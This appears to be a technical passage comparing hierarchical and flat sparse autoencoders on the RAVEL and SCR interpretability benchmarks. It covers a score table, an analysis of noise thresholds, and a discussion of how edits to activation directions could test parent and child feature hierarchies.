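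Spurious correlation removal (SCR) is the earlier test of removing a misleading concept from a classifier. For example, a researcher trains a probe to recognize a profession using only data in which everyone in that profession is male, so the probe may rely on gender. The researcher then switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the gap to an unbiased probe closes. SCR measures the effect of this ablation on the probe's output, so it can't show whether the network's later layers use the feature.

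Luo and colleagues ran both benchmarks on the Luo HSAE and on flat SAEs of the same sizes. Higher is better.

| Latents | RAVEL, Luo HSAE / flat | SCR, Luo HSAE / flat |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.521 / 0.539 | 0.272 / 0.245 |
| 4,096 | 0.582 / 0.609 | 0.286 / 0.302 |
| 8,192 | 0.627 / 0.627 | 0.314 / 0.320 |
| 16,384 | 0.654 / 0.661 | 0.324 / 0.338 |

At the largest size, the flat SAE leads on both, by 0.007 and 0.014. Whether these differences are meaningful depends on how much the scores vary when the same SAE is scored repeatedly. Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds and calculated that two single scores must differ by about 3.93 standard deviations for the difference to be reliable. For a public SAE with 16,384 latents at a neighboring layer of the same network, this threshold is about 0.012 for RAVEL and 0.043 for SCR with 20 latents removed, the setting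 Luo and colleagues used.

Both leads at the largest size are below these thresholds, as is every SCR difference in the table. The flat SAE's RAVEL leads of 0.018 and 0.027 at the two smallest sizes exceed the threshold, which is mild evidence that imposing the hierarchy made small dictionaries slightly worse at isolating single facts. But each score comes from a single training run, and the thresholds don't include the variation between runs.

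SCR is the less trustworthy of the two benchmarks. In the synthetic tests, its correlation with an SAE's true quality was positive when it removed 10 latents but had already fallen to −0.31 at 50. Luo and colleagues removed 20, where the sign of the correlation is uncertain. On Gemma 2 2B, SCR scores sometimes fell as training went on. A comparison of four Matryoshka variants produced a different winner for each of three training seeds, whether SCR removed 5, 10 or 50 latents. Chanin recommends against using SCR at all.

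RAVEL did better in the audit. Its disentanglement score was one of seven measures, out of 34, that could be used to tell the four Matryoshka variants apart from training noise. But nobody has checked RAVEL against known features, because it requires a real language model.

Chanin also shuffled the decoder directions among an SAE's latents, which doesn't change when each latent fires. The RAVEL score dropped from 0.697 to 0.290 and the SCR score from 0.208 to about zero, while sparse-probing accuracy stayed at 0.86. So both benchmarks are sensitive to whether a latent points in the right direction, unlike counts of how often latents fire together. The RAVEL result also shows that the bottom of its scale is near 0.29, so a score of 0.65 is less impressive than it would be on a scale starting at zero.

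Neither benchmark evaluates the tree, because Luo and colleagues scored each level separately. RAVEL could be turned into a small test of hierarchy, since being in France implies being in Europe. One edit would change a city's country (the child) and should leave its continent (the parent) unchanged. The reverse edit would change the continent and keep the country. The test would need separate scores for these pairs of attributes, but Luo and colleagues report one overall figure.

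### Whether the test favors either approach

In principle, the same intervention tests apply to imposed and inferred hierarchies. Either kind of link supplies a parent direction and a child direction, and the network's response to an edit doesn't depend on how the researcher found them. Even a hard gate in the dictionary can't make the network's later layers use a parent direction such as "animal".

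This holds only if the researcher edits the network's activation directly. In the Tree SAE, setting the parent latent to zero and letting the gate respond would also switch off the child, so both kinds of output would fall regardless of how the network uses the parent and child.

The Muchane H-SAE suits the test best because it makes a clean edit easiest. It stores "corgi" as the "dog" direction plus a separate sublatent, so a researcher can swap the sublatent and leave the parent in place, although the two directions may still overlap. In the Luo HSAE, training pushes the children's contributions to add up to the parent's, so each child contains much of its parent, which makes a clean edit harder. Flat dictionaries have the same problem wherever absorption has occurred.

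If researchers ablate whole latents, an imposed hierarchy with separate refinements could beat an inferred one even when both have found the same parent. They can remove most of this advantage by first subtracting the parent's component from every child direction in both kinds of dictionary. This correction doesn't help an inferred hierarchy that missed the link between parent and child, but that is a real fault and should count against it.
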